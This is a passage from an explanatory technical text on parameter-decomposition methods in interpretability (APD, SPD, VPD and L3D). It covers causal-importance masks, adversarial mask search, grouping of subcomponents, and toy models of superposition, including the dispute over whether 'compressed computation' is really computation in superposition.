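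The penalty can also split a single general mechanism, such as the weights that feed the "cat OR car" neuron in the previous section, so its strength matters. Bushnaq and colleagues set it to half the strength of the ordinary minimality penalty, but they are not confident that this is optimal. They report that a much weaker setting tends to produce fewer subcomponents, which have too many unrelated roles.

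### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, as do the rotation that computes "three days later" and a fact stored across layers. SPD and VPD therefore need a second step that groups subcomponents into full components. The SPD paper left this step implicit because the mechanisms of its toy networks were already known, so it was clear which subcomponents belonged together.

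VPD has an explicit method, which returns to the description-length cost from APD. If there are k groups, the cost of a group is

s × (log₂(k) + α × r)

where r is the number of subcomponents in the group and s is the number of tokens on which at least one of them is important. The log₂(k) term is the cost of naming the group, and the α term is the cost of describing its weights. A small α favours large groups that recur across many inputs, and a large α favours small groups that are easy to inspect on any one input.

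Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits. Two subcomponents are each important on 100 tokens, 80 of which they share. Their description length is 200 × (10 + α) if they stay separate and 120 × (10 + 2α) if they are merged, because at least one of them is important on 120 tokens. The two lengths are equal at α = 20, and merging is better below that. At α = 5, for example, the lengths are 3,000 separate and 2,400 merged, while at α = 30 they are 8,000 and 8,400.

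The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It usually picks at random from the few merges that give the lowest value of the objective it minimizes, which helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor grouping. It continues until only one group is left, then returns to the step at which further merging stopped reducing the objective.

This method groups only subcomponents that are important on the same token, which is a problem for attention. An induction head, for example, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will come next. Its query weights act at the current position and its key weights at an earlier one. These may never be important on the same token, in which case nothing in the method favors grouping them, however closely they work together. Grouping also can't undo excessive splitting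 by the frequency penalty. If the penalty has divided one mechanism into pieces that act on separate tokens, the algorithm will almost never merge them.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully. They thought this didn't matter much, because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis. As a result, most of VPD's findings are about parts of mechanisms, and nobody has shown that the method can assemble complete mechanisms in a language model.

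The best available comparison of grouping methods is Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an unreviewed report on Goodfire's website. Mayner tested ten measures of whether two subcomponents belong together, using 20 existing decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms. He scored each grouping on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. He had predicted that the best measure would be Fisher similarity, which compares how subcomponents affect the network's output, but it scored −0.01. Continuous coactivation, which measures how closely the causal importances of two subcomponents rise and fall together, scored 0.99.

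This supports the general idea behind VPD's grouping. Mayner also tested versions that, like VPD, treat each subcomponent as either important or unimportant. These scored 0.98 with a cut-off of 0.1 and 0.76 with VPD's default of 0.01. The 0.76 figure is quite uncertain, but it suggests that the default should be re-examined. Mayner also supplied the correct number of groups in these tests, whereas VPD has to determine it through α. On 27 artificial decompositions in which the importances contained no information about the correct groups, coactivation did no better than chance, while Fisher similarity scored 0.36.

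Nobody knows the correct grouping for the 67-million-parameter language model, so Mayner measured how well a limited selection of groups could replace the whole model. Groups based on continuous coactivation preserved the model's predictions better than groups based on the two main alternatives. The coactivation groups were also much more important for completing brackets and choosing pronouns, but the alternatives disturbed unrelated text less.

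### What rank leaves out

Counting rank layer by layer favours mechanisms that sit in one layer. Suppose a network computes a function with one MLP, using one rank-one piece to write to its neurons and another to read from them. The total rank is two. If the network spreads essentially the same computation over two MLPs, it needs such a pair in each, so the total rank is four. SPD and VPD share this bias with APD because both count the important subcomponents in every matrix, and VPD's grouping cost also sums rank across matrices.

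APD may have shown the effect in a network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. The network approximates four trigonometric functions with ten neurons each, usually spread over two layers. APD recovered four approximately correct components, but some output weights from two of them ended up in other components. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have discouraged components from having only a few weights in a layer. They also say that APD was unusually hard to train on this network, which could equally explain the errors. The example they show is the best of many runs.

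They would prefer a measure that doesn't depend on how a network divides its computation into layers. One speculative candidate is a variant of the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the training loss constrains a set of weights.

Even a measure that treated all layers alike would describe only the weights, not the computation. A rank-one piece that writes to 3,072 neurons, each responding in its own nonlinear way, could be far harder to understand than a rank-one piece that writes to a single neuron. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues warn that their combination of rank and frequency may also fail in ways they haven't yet found. Their preliminary tests suggest that subcomponents interact at neurons more simply than they would in the worst case, but they consider this evidence far from definitive.

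## Deciding which parts an input uses

Minimality requires each input to use as few parts as possible, so every method needs a way to tell which parts an input uses. The direct way is to remove parts and check whether the output changes. Removing them one at a time isn't enough, because the effect of removing one part can depend on which others are still there. But testing every combination is impossible, because a network decomposed into 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰, even if we only keep each part whole or remove it entirely. Each method therefore uses a substitute that takes less computation.

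### Gradients and a guessed number

APD estimates the effect of removing a component without removing it. It uses the gradient of an output with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the output changes with each weight. If the gradient for two weights is (3, −1) and a component's entries for those weights are (0.5, 0.5), the inner product is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so removing the component should lower the output by about 1. For each input, APD combines a component's estimates over all the outputs into one number, called the component's attribution.

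A training step then works like this:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, and compute the gradient of each output.
2. Calculate every component's attribution on every input.
3. Keep the highest attributions in the whole batch, and treat those components as active on those inputs.
4. For each input, add up its active components to get a reduced set of weights, and run the network again with these weights.
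5. Adjust the components to reduce the difference between the two outputs.

Step 3 is called batch top-k. If the batch has 1,000 inputs and the researcher allows two components per input on average, APD keeps the 2,000 highest attributions across the batch, so one input may get five components and another none.

Step 5 makes the active components better at reproducing the output, which should also raise their attributions on those inputs. Braun and colleagues sometimes also trained the reduced network to match some of the original network's hidden activations, because the components could otherwise learn to produce the same output through a different computation.

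The researcher has to choose k, the average number of components active per input. If an input uses one mechanism and k is 2, the method can split that mechanism across two components. If k is too small, a component may combine several mechanisms, or some inputs may lack components they need. The right value is known for a toy network but not for a language model.

The gradient can also give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and its score for the first is 10 higher than for the second. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the first answer a probability of 0.99995. If one component is responsible for the whole difference, removing it lowers the probability to 0.5. But at 0.99995 the probability hardly responds to small changes in the score, so the gradient gives an estimated fall of only about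 0.0005. APD could then leave out this component even though the network's choice depends on it.

Braun and colleagues suspected that the gradients were one reason APD was so sensitive to its settings. They had less trouble with their larger toy networks, so part of the problem may have been the heavy interference between features in very small ones. They suggested several remedies, including learning a mask for each component on each input, which is close to what SPD does.

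### Causal importance and random masks

SPD replaces the attributions with actual ablations. The causal importance g of a subcomponent determines how far we are allowed to shrink it on a given input. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r, the source, can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 0.6, the mask lies between 0.6 and 1, so we can shrink the subcomponent by up to 40%. The masked matrix is

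W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_Cu_Cv_Cᵀ

The network should give approximately the same output for every possible choice of the sources. There are infinitely many choices, so SPD draws each source at random from 0 to 1, which is the same as drawing each mask uniformly from [g, 1]. The stochastic reconstruction loss compares the outputs:

L_stochastic = (1/S) × the sum over S random draws of D(output with W′, output with W)

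D measures the difference between two outputs. It can be the squared error for a toy network. For a language model it is the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of next-token probabilities differs from another. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per step (S = 1) was enough, since SPD makes new draws at every step.

This loss has a useless solution. If every g is 1, every mask is 1, so the masked network is just the sum of the subcomponents, which faithfulness already keeps close to the original. The reconstruction loss is then almost zero, and we have learned nothing about which parts matter. SPD therefore adds a penalty on importance:

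L_importance = the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents in all matrices

with p greater than 0. Together, the two losses favour the smallest importances that still allow the network to survive the ablations.

### One training step with three subcomponents

We can follow a step in the earlier example of three arrows at 120 degrees, with one subcomponent for each arrow. Suppose the input contains only the first feature, at strength 1. The original network outputs (1, 0, 0). Early in training, the predicted importances might be 0.9, 0.2 and 0:

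| Subcomponent | Importance g | Source r | Mask m | Inner product with input | Masked value | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.5 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 0 |

The masked network outputs (0.95, 0, 0), so the squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025. With p = 1 and a coefficient of 0.003, which SPD used for its smallest toy network, the importance penalty is 0.003 × (0.9 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.0033.

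Gradient descent now adjusts the importances. Raising the first importance slightly moves its mask towards 1 and reduces the squared error at a rate of 2 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. The penalty rises at a rate of only 0.003, so the first importance goes up. Changing the second importance doesn't affect the output, because the ReLU discards the negative value, so the penalty alone acts on this importance and lowers it. The third importance is already 0.

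The same step adjusts the subcomponents. The output of 0.95 is too low, which pushes the first subcomponent to grow. But the three subcomponents already add up to the matrix, so the faithfulness penalty resists any growth.

Over many random draws, these adjustments bring the importances close to (1, 0, 0), where the total loss for this input is 0.003. Setting all three to 1 would also reproduce the output perfectly, but the penalty would be 0.009. Setting all three to 0 would avoid the penalty, but the first mask would then range from 0 to 1, and the squared error would average one third. The first importance settles just above 0.995 rather than at 1, because lowering it slightly from 1 reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

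Each subcomponent is multiplied by a number drawn at random from a range, and its importance sets only the lower end of that range. If each subcomponent were multiplied directly by its importance, training could choose importances that steer the output. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that a decomposition trained with direct multiplication reproduces the output almost perfectly, but they say this wouldn't show that it had captured any more of the network's computation.

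Random masks also change which values of the exponent p work in the sparsity penalty. Sparse autoencoders need p to be at most 1, because with p = 2 they could reduce the penalty by splitting latents. A latent with activation 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1, but two copies with activation 0.5 have a total penalty of only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. In SPD, splitting an important subcomponent in two doubles the penalty, because the network needs both halves and each therefore has an importance near 1.

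### The full SPD loss

Masking every matrix at once makes the training signal noisy. SPD therefore adds a second reconstruction loss, which masks one matrix at a time, leaves the others as they were, and still measures the error at the network's final output. The full loss is

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁L_stochastic + β₂L_layerwise + β₃L_importance

where the β coefficients set the strength of each term.

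SPD no longer needs a value for k, but the researcher still has to choose β₃. APD's k fixes how many components the inputs use on average, whether or not the network uses that many. β₃ instead sets how strongly SPD penalizes using subcomponents, so the number in use depends on how much worse the network does without them. β₃ can still be set badly, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several checks in the SPD paper. One is that at least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs, since β₃ is probably too high if they don't. Another is to insert a known mechanism into the network, such as a matrix that copies its input unchanged, and see whether the decomposition recovers it.

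### Where the importances come from

Measuring every importance directly would take too many ablations, so SPD trains a function to predict them. Each subcomponent has its own small network, usually with 16 hidden neurons. The network's only input is the inner product of the subcomponent's v with the incoming activations, and its output, limited to between 0 and 1, is the predicted importance.

With a plain limit, once the prediction for the third subcomponent in the example fell below 0, small changes to the prediction would leave the subcomponent's importance at 0. The gradient would then be 0, and it could never become important again. SPD therefore uses a small slope of 0.01 below 0. This also allowed slightly negative masks, which Bushnaq and colleagues later found made training unstable. VPD keeps the small gradient but never lets the mask go below 0.

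Looking at one inner product is enough for the toy networks, but importance in a language model also depends on the rest of the network. VPD predicts all the importances together with a transformer of its own. It works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the text and record the activations that enter each of the 24 decomposed matrices. This gives 27,648 numbers per token.
2. Rescale each matrix's activations to a standard size, join them into one list, and project the list down to 2,048 numbers.
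3. Pass these through eight transformer layers with 16 attention heads each.
4. Convert the result into 38,912 importances for each token, one for every subcomponent, and limit them to the range from 0 to 1.

The attention in step 3 runs in both directions, so the importances for a token can depend on later text. This makes sense because a subcomponent may matter at one token only because a later token attends to it. Based on the dimensions listed in the VPD paper, this transformer has about 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps explain.

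A predictor this powerful would be suspicious in a sparse autoencoder, because a feature that only a very complicated function can find in the activations may come from the function rather than the network. Bushnaq and colleagues argue in the SPD paper that parameter decomposition can use any function to predict importances, because ablations test whether the network can do without the subcomponents predicted to be unimportant. This argument holds only to the extent that the ablations are demanding.

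### Searching for the worst masks

Random ablations turned out to be too weak a test for language models. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input. Half of them each add 0.1 to an output and the other half each subtract 0.1, so their total effect is zero. With random masks, the output typically shifts by about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. But if we remove all 50 that subtract and keep all 50 that add, the output shifts by 5. A random draw would almost never produce this combination, so it barely affects the average loss.

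Bushnaq and colleagues found that without protection against such cases, some permitted masks made the model's predictions worse than random guessing. VPD therefore also looks for damaging masks. It uses the same formula, m = g + (1 − g) × r, but it chooses the sources by gradient ascent. It computes how the reconstruction loss changes with each source, moves each source in the direction that increases the loss, and returns it to the range from 0 to 1 if it leaves that range. The resulting loss is

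L_adversarial = the maximum over sources r of D(output with W′, output with W)

In the three-arrow example, this search lowers the first source from 0.5 to 0. The first mask falls from 0.95 to 0.9, and the squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.01. This makes the pressure to raise the first importance four times as strong. The search can't change the mask of a subcomponent whose importance is exactly 1, because that mask is 1 for any source value.

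A thorough search for every text would take many extra passes through the network at each step, and it could also exploit harmless noise in a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues would ideally use one set of sources for the whole dataset, but that would take too much compute. As a compromise, they train with a persistent adversary. Each training step uses 64 texts of 512 tokens, and VPD keeps a separate source for every subcomponent at each of these 32,768 positions, or about 1.3 billion sources in total. The sources carry over to the next 64 texts. VPD updates them three times per step, moving each by roughly 0.01 at a time. A source therefore takes about 33 training steps to go from 0 to 1, while the text at its position changes at every step. The search can accumulate damage over many steps but has little opportunity to fit any one text.

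The persistent adversary is a shortcut, and during training it could in principle get stuck on a poor set of sources that no longer expose the real weaknesses. Evaluation therefore uses a separate search that starts from new sources for each batch, shares them across all the texts in the batch, and takes more steps. At the end of training, this search caused a KL divergence of 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the persistent adversary.

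VPD also reduced the compute needed for the random ablations. Masking one matrix at a time, as SPD does, would need 24 passes through the language model at every step. VPD instead picks a random number from 1 to 24 for each token and masks that many matrices, chosen at random. Different tokens in the same text therefore have different matrices masked, and a single pass covers cases ranging from one masked matrix to all 24. VPD uses the same method for the adversarial masks.

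### The full VPD loss

With the coefficients used for the language model, the loss is

L_VPD = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_stochastic + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10,000,000 L_Δ

The last two terms are the frequency penalty and the penalty on the size of the Δ-components. L_Δ is an average over individual weights and ended at 0.0000024, which is why its coefficient is so large. Multiplied by that coefficient, it made up 24.0 of the final total of 24.6, so the total is a poor measure of a decomposition's quality. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend watching the damage from a newly optimised adversary and the number of subcomponents in use per token.

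The method keeps the random ablations partly because training can stall early without them. They also prevent the decomposition from handling rare worst cases well but typical cases poorly.

The exponent p in the importance penalty starts at 2 because large values are easier to train with. At p = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, so the penalty does little to push it to zero. At the final value of p = 0.4, the same importance adds about 0.4, and the penalty is much closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance.

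VPD still needs tuning, and is most sensitive to the learning rates for the decomposition and the adversary and to the coefficient on importance. If that coefficient is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly. If it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. Since no single trade-off between accuracy and explanation length suits every purpose, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a future version that predicts how accurate an explanation must be before each subcomponent matters. A single decomposition could then provide both short and detailed explanations.

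### Decomposing the gradients instead

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, a method for finding parts of a network from its gradients instead of dividing up the weights themselves. L3D relies on the observation that a weight the network doesn't use on an input has a gradient of zero there, at least for small changes. The gradient on each input should therefore combine only the parts that the input uses.

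For each input, L3D picks another input at random and measures how far apart the network's two outputs are. It then computes the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights, holding the second output fixed as a reference. The researchers also considered using an average output or a uniform one as the reference. All three seemed to work in early trials on toy networks, but the researchers thought a real output from another input was the least biased.

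The three arrows show why this can work. If the input contains only the first feature, the ReLU switches off the second and third outputs, so small changes to the weights that feed them have no effect. The gradient is then a multiple of the first subcomponent, whichever reference L3D picks. Inputs with only the second or third feature give multiples of the other two subcomponents.

To separate the parts when several are in use, L3D learns two matrices, V_in and V_out, such that

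gradient ≈ V_out × Λ × V_in × gradient

V_in turns the gradient into one number for each learned direction in parameter space. Λ keeps the largest of these numbers across the batch and sets the rest to zero, and V_out rebuilds the gradient from what remains. This works much like a sparse autoencoder, but on gradients instead of activations. The columns of V_out are the network's parts, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks. They restrict each subnetwork to low rank.

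L3D was first tested on four toy networks. The first stores five features in two dimensions. L3D found a subnetwork for each feature, with directions almost exactly parallel to the true ones, though 19% of the gradient remained unexplained. The second network computes ten outputs as weighted sums of ten inputs, using only five hidden neurons. L3D found a subnetwork for each input, with an error of 6.4%, and the weights recovered from the subnetworks closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92). In the third network, the inputs came in groups of five that were always present together. L3D found the groups and left its spare subnetworks unused. Subnetworks of rank one reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as those of rank five, although computing a group's outputs should take rank five.

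The last toy network squares each of five inputs using four hidden layers. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but with an error of 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to their choice of k. They always kept the top 10% of the numbers, which with five subnetworks is an average of half a subnetwork per input. Like APD, L3D therefore requires the researcher to guess how many parts an input uses.

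The researchers also moved the weights along one subnetwork's direction to see which outputs changed. In the squaring network, this mainly affected the matching output, and other outputs began to change only when the weights moved much further. This suggests that gradients can predict the effects of fairly large weight changes in these networks.

The tests on real networks were small and mostly qualitative. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one attention layer of a language model trained on simple children's stories into 100 subnetworks, with an error of 40%. They judged most of the subnetworks interpretable. For example, one strongly affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank". In one block of an image classifier, the error was lower, at 23%, but the subnetworks were harder to interpret and 40% of them were never used.

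L3D's subnetworks do not have to add up to the network's weights, so there is no definite amount of a subnetwork to remove. Moving the weights far enough along a subnetwork's direction switched off a computation in the simplest toy network, but Chrisman and colleagues say this is less straightforward in more complicated networks. They measure how much an input uses a subnetwork by the size of the number that V_in produces, averaged over many references. This is still an estimate from gradients, so it could miss a part that matters only when we remove it completely, like the one behind the 0.99995 probability.

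## Superposition in small networks

If decomposing the weights avoids the problems caused by overlapping features, the methods should recover the right parts from networks with known superposition. Researchers test this on toy networks small enough that they think they know the mechanisms in advance. The methods return the expected parts in the simplest networks, but in a slightly harder one, the expected answer turned out to be doubtful.

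### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard test network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reproduce it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In the smallest version that Braun and colleagues decomposed, x lists five features, each either absent or present with a strength between 0 and 1. The matrix W has two rows and five columns, so it compresses the five numbers into two, and its transpose Wᵀ expands the two back into five. Column c of W, written w_c, is the direction that represents feature c in the two-dimensional layer. If features are rarely present together, training often arranges the five columns as the corners of a regular pentagon.

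We can work out by hand why a pentagon is useful. Neighbouring columns are 72 degrees apart and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart. The cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809. Suppose each column has length 1.203, so that its inner product with itself is 1.447. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, then WᵀWx is

(1.447, 0.447, −1.171, −1.171, 0.447)

ReLU alone would remove the two negative numbers, but it would leave 0.447 for features 2 and 5. A bias of −0.447 brings both of these down to zero and lowers the first number to 1, so the output is exactly right. (These values are chosen to make the example exact. A trained network has to compromise between many inputs.)

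The bias works less well on other inputs:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, at strength 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1, at strength 0.5 | (0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2, at strength 1 | (1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3, at strength 1 | (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) |

The worst error is in the last row, where the columns for features 1 and 3 add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along column 2. The network therefore outputs feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3, which are present. The pentagon is a good solution only if such pairs are rare.

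### One part for each column

The natural way to split W is to keep one column at a time. If e_c is the vector with 1 in position c and 0 everywhere else, then

W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + w₃e₃ᵀ + w₄e₄ᵀ + w₅e₅ᵀ

Piece c is a rank-one matrix that reads feature c from the input and writes w_c. When only feature 1 is present, we can replace W with w₁e₁ᵀ in both places where the network uses it. The other four outputs then equal the bias, −0.447, before the ReLU, which sets them to zero, as it does with the full W. The five pieces are therefore faithful, minimal on inputs with one feature, and as simple as a nonzero matrix can be. Braun and colleagues take them to be the network's mechanisms.

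As with the three arrows, singular value decomposition can return at most two pieces. For a regular pentagon, the two singular values are equal, so the method doesn't determine which two pieces to use.

The five pieces write to five different directions in a two-dimensional layer. These directions form an overcomplete set, meaning that there are more of them than the layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find such a set directly, whereas here it is a by-product of splitting the weights. The directions overlap in the activations, but the pieces are perpendicular in the ten-dimensional parameter space, because no two of them share a nonzero entry of W.

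Braun and colleagues expect something similar in larger networks. The directions that parts read should line up with activations that actually occur, and the directions they write should line up with changes that affect the output. A decomposition of the weights should then ignore any direction in the activations that nothing later in the network uses. Nothing in an ordinary sparse autoencoder's training makes it ignore such a direction, because it is trained to reconstruct the whole activation.

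### Direction and length

To measure how closely the learned parts matched the expected ones, Braun and colleagues compared columns. For each column of W, they found the part whose corresponding column pointed in the most similar direction, and they averaged the cosines of the angles. They also averaged the ratios of the two columns' lengths. Both scores are 1 for a perfect match. They tested two networks, the one with five features in two dimensions and a larger one with 40 features in ten. Bushnaq and colleagues later repeated the tests with SPD:

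| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of about 4 degrees, so APD's directions were nearly right, but its parts were too short. Since the parts still added up to W, the missing length must have been in other parts. Braun and colleagues suspect that each part picked up small amounts of the other columns because this helped it reproduce the interference in the network's output.

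SPD avoids this shrinkage because it penalizes the causal importances rather than the size of the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is one reason SPD is easier to train.

SPD was also more reliable than APD. On the five-feature network, it started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Different random seeds gave the same result. APD succeeded on this network only after Braun and colleagues changed how they calculated the attributions, taking gradients from the decomposed network instead of the original one. The change didn't help on other networks.

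These two scores can't detect a part that contains too much. The undivided matrix W would score 1.000 on both, because each of its columns matches itself perfectly. For the five-feature network, plots rule out this problem by showing one main column per part. SPD's rank-one restriction also helps, since a subcomponent whose columns all lie along a single line can't match two columns that point along different lines. SPD scored almost as well when Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ, while APD failed on that network.

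### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

The pentagon network only stores features and reads them back. *Toy Models of Superposition* also proposed that networks could compute in superposition. Its example is the absolute value, which a network can calculate as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two neurons per feature unless features share neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) developed the theory by showing how one MLP layer can approximate the logical AND of every pair of features, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 features.

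Braun and colleagues trained a network on a simpler task of this kind. There are 100 input features, each present on 1% of inputs with a value x between −1 and 1, and the network should output x + ReLU(x) for each one. A fixed random matrix gives every feature its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The residual stream carries x to the output, so the MLP only has to add ReLU(x), but it has to do this for 100 features with only 50 neurons.

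The trained network had a lower error than an obvious solution that uses one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. It treated all 100 features about equally, using several neurons for each, but its outputs were too small. For a feature with value 1, it produced about 1.6 instead of 2. The researchers called this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

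APD started with 130 parts, more than the 100 functions, because some parts usually become inactive on every input during training. It learned a part for each function, and each part used roughly the same neurons as the original network did for that function.

The choice of k, the average number of active parts per input, caused some errors. An input has one feature on average, but the number varies, so Braun and colleagues set k to 1.28. In a batch of 256 inputs, APD then had to activate about 328 parts for about 256 features. It used the extra activations to spread some functions over several parts, which also made those parts too weak. With k = 1, it spread fewer functions over several parts, but more parts computed two complete functions each.

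The researchers then tested whether the parts were separate. On each input, they ablated a random half of the parts but kept those responsible for the features present. The error rose only slightly, but it rose a lot when the ablated half included the responsible parts. This supports an assumption the whole approach needs, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. Under this assumption, a network's mechanisms add up in its weights, and we can remove the unused ones in any combination without changing the output.

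However, the errors formed two clusters in both tests because some parts also contained a piece of a second function. Removing such a part caused a large error only when the second feature was present. The average error would not have shown this. Removing a random half is also a fairly mild test compared with VPD's later search for the worst masks.

### Two answers for the output matrix

The MLP's input matrix carries the residual stream to the neurons, and its output matrix carries the neurons' activations back. APD split both matrices into about 100 parts, one for each feature. Five months later, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same kind of network with SPD, and their result agreed with APD's only for the input matrix. SPD split that matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per feature. These matched the original weights more closely than APD's parts had, and none contained part of a second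 function.

SPD split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents, and an input with a single feature needed many of them at once. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the 50 subcomponents form one part of rank 50, the whole output matrix. They say they were originally unsure which answer to expect, but they now think APD's answer was wrong because of a poor choice of k.

The architecture gives a reason to favor SPD. The ReLU after the input matrix can discard the small contributions that unneeded parts make, but nothing after the output matrix can. The 100 features produce 100 patterns of activation over 50 neurons, so the patterns can't all be perpendicular. A part of the output matrix that reads the pattern for feature 1 therefore also responds to some of the other patterns. Its response goes straight to the output, so removing the part changes the output even when feature 1 is absent.

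SPD's decomposition also depends on a setting, the strength of its importance penalty. When Bushnaq and colleagues made the penalty too weak, several subcomponents of the input matrix became important for the same feature. When they made it too strong, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one piece per feature, much as APD had. Importances that should have been 1 also fell far below it, and the masked network reproduced the original badly. These two signs are good evidence against the 100-way split, and using them doesn't require knowing the correct decomposition in advance. Still, the APD paper had counted this network as a success because APD recovered the known mechanisms, and for half of the weights the mechanisms weren't known.

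### Spreading the neurons over several layers

Braun and colleagues also trained a version with two MLPs of 25 neurons each. APD again found a part for each function, and these parts had weights in both layers, as the researchers wanted from a method that isn't tied to the architecture. But more of the parts computed two functions than in the one-layer network.

SPD gave cleaner results on the two-layer network. It found subcomponents for each of the 100 functions in both input matrices, and again found that the output matrices belong to one part of rank 50, now spread over two layers. Bushnaq and colleagues then tried a third network, with 51 neurons in three layers and 102 functions. SPD found the corresponding structure, with a part of rank 51 for the output matrices, while APD had difficulty with networks of more than two layers.

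These results varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' effects were slightly but consistently larger than those of the original weights, and the researchers don't know why. SPD also had an easier task than APD in one respect, because APD had to learn which pieces in different layers belong together.

### Does the network compute in superposition?

The researchers had all assumed that the network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, argue that its low error has another cause. The SPD paper cites an earlier version of their criticism from 2025.

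The problem lies in the residual stream. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.03 in size. The residual stream therefore delivers each feature along with a little of all the others. If E is the random matrix, the residual stream carries EᵀEx to the output instead of x, so the MLP has to make up the difference. It is in effect learning

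ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

and I is the identity matrix. Bhagat and colleagues call M the mixing matrix, because it mixes other features into each feature's target. They show that the original network is equivalent to a plain MLP trained on this target.

The network's advantage depends on the mixing term, even though the term seems to give the MLP extra work. When the researchers set M to zero, the trained network did no better than the solution that ignores half of the functions. That solution has an error of 0.0833 per feature, because the ignored functions have an average squared error of 1/6 and the other half have none. With random mixing matrices, the error fell as the entries grew to about 0.03 in size, then rose for larger entries.

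Bhagat and colleagues tested whether mixing was needed only to help training find a clever solution that would then work without it. They trained a network with mixing and then continued training it without mixing. Its error immediately went back to 0.0833.

They also found that the neurons read and write mostly within the 50 directions that correspond to the positive eigenvalues of M, which M preserves without flipping. This suggests that the network lowers its error by fitting the most useful half of the mixing matrix. This explanation is incomplete, because weights that the researchers constructed from M alone also had an error below 0.0833 but didn't match the trained network's error, and they looked different from its weights. Shi and colleagues conclude that beating a simple baseline isn't enough to show how a network works.

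The criticism doesn't make the decompositions wrong, since APD and SPD decompose whatever weights training produced, and the ablation tests apply to those weights. But the experiment is now much weaker evidence that the methods can separate computations in superposition, because this network may not contain any. The expected answer is also more doubtful, because the researchers inferred the mechanisms partly from the task they had in mind, and the MLP was learning a different one.

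### A network that probably does

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repaired the test network by removing the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and by training on the fourth power of the error instead of its square.

A small example shows why the second change matters. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and have an error of 1 on another, or have an error of 0.7 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 and 0.98, so the two solutions score almost the same. The fourth powers of the errors add up to 1 and 0.48, which clearly favours spreading the error over both functions.

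With squared error, the repaired network still learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the solution that ignores half. Every other exponent above 2 that the researchers tried had a similar effect.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explained most of how the network works. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output matrix roughly reverses the input matrix, so it reads each feature from the neurons that encode it. To test this, they moved the activations that one feature produced onto another feature's set of neurons, for every pair with sets of the same size. The largest output was always the second feature's. Once the sets are known, three numbers are enough to describe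 a network whose loss is 1.13 times that of the trained one.

This network could also help settle the question of the output matrix. When a single feature is present with a positive value, almost no neurons outside its set are active. If we split the output matrix into 50 rank-one pieces, one for each neuron, such an input would need only about five to seven of them. A decomposition that returned a single always-active part of rank 50 would therefore be poor, even though SPD's similar answer for the original network may be right.

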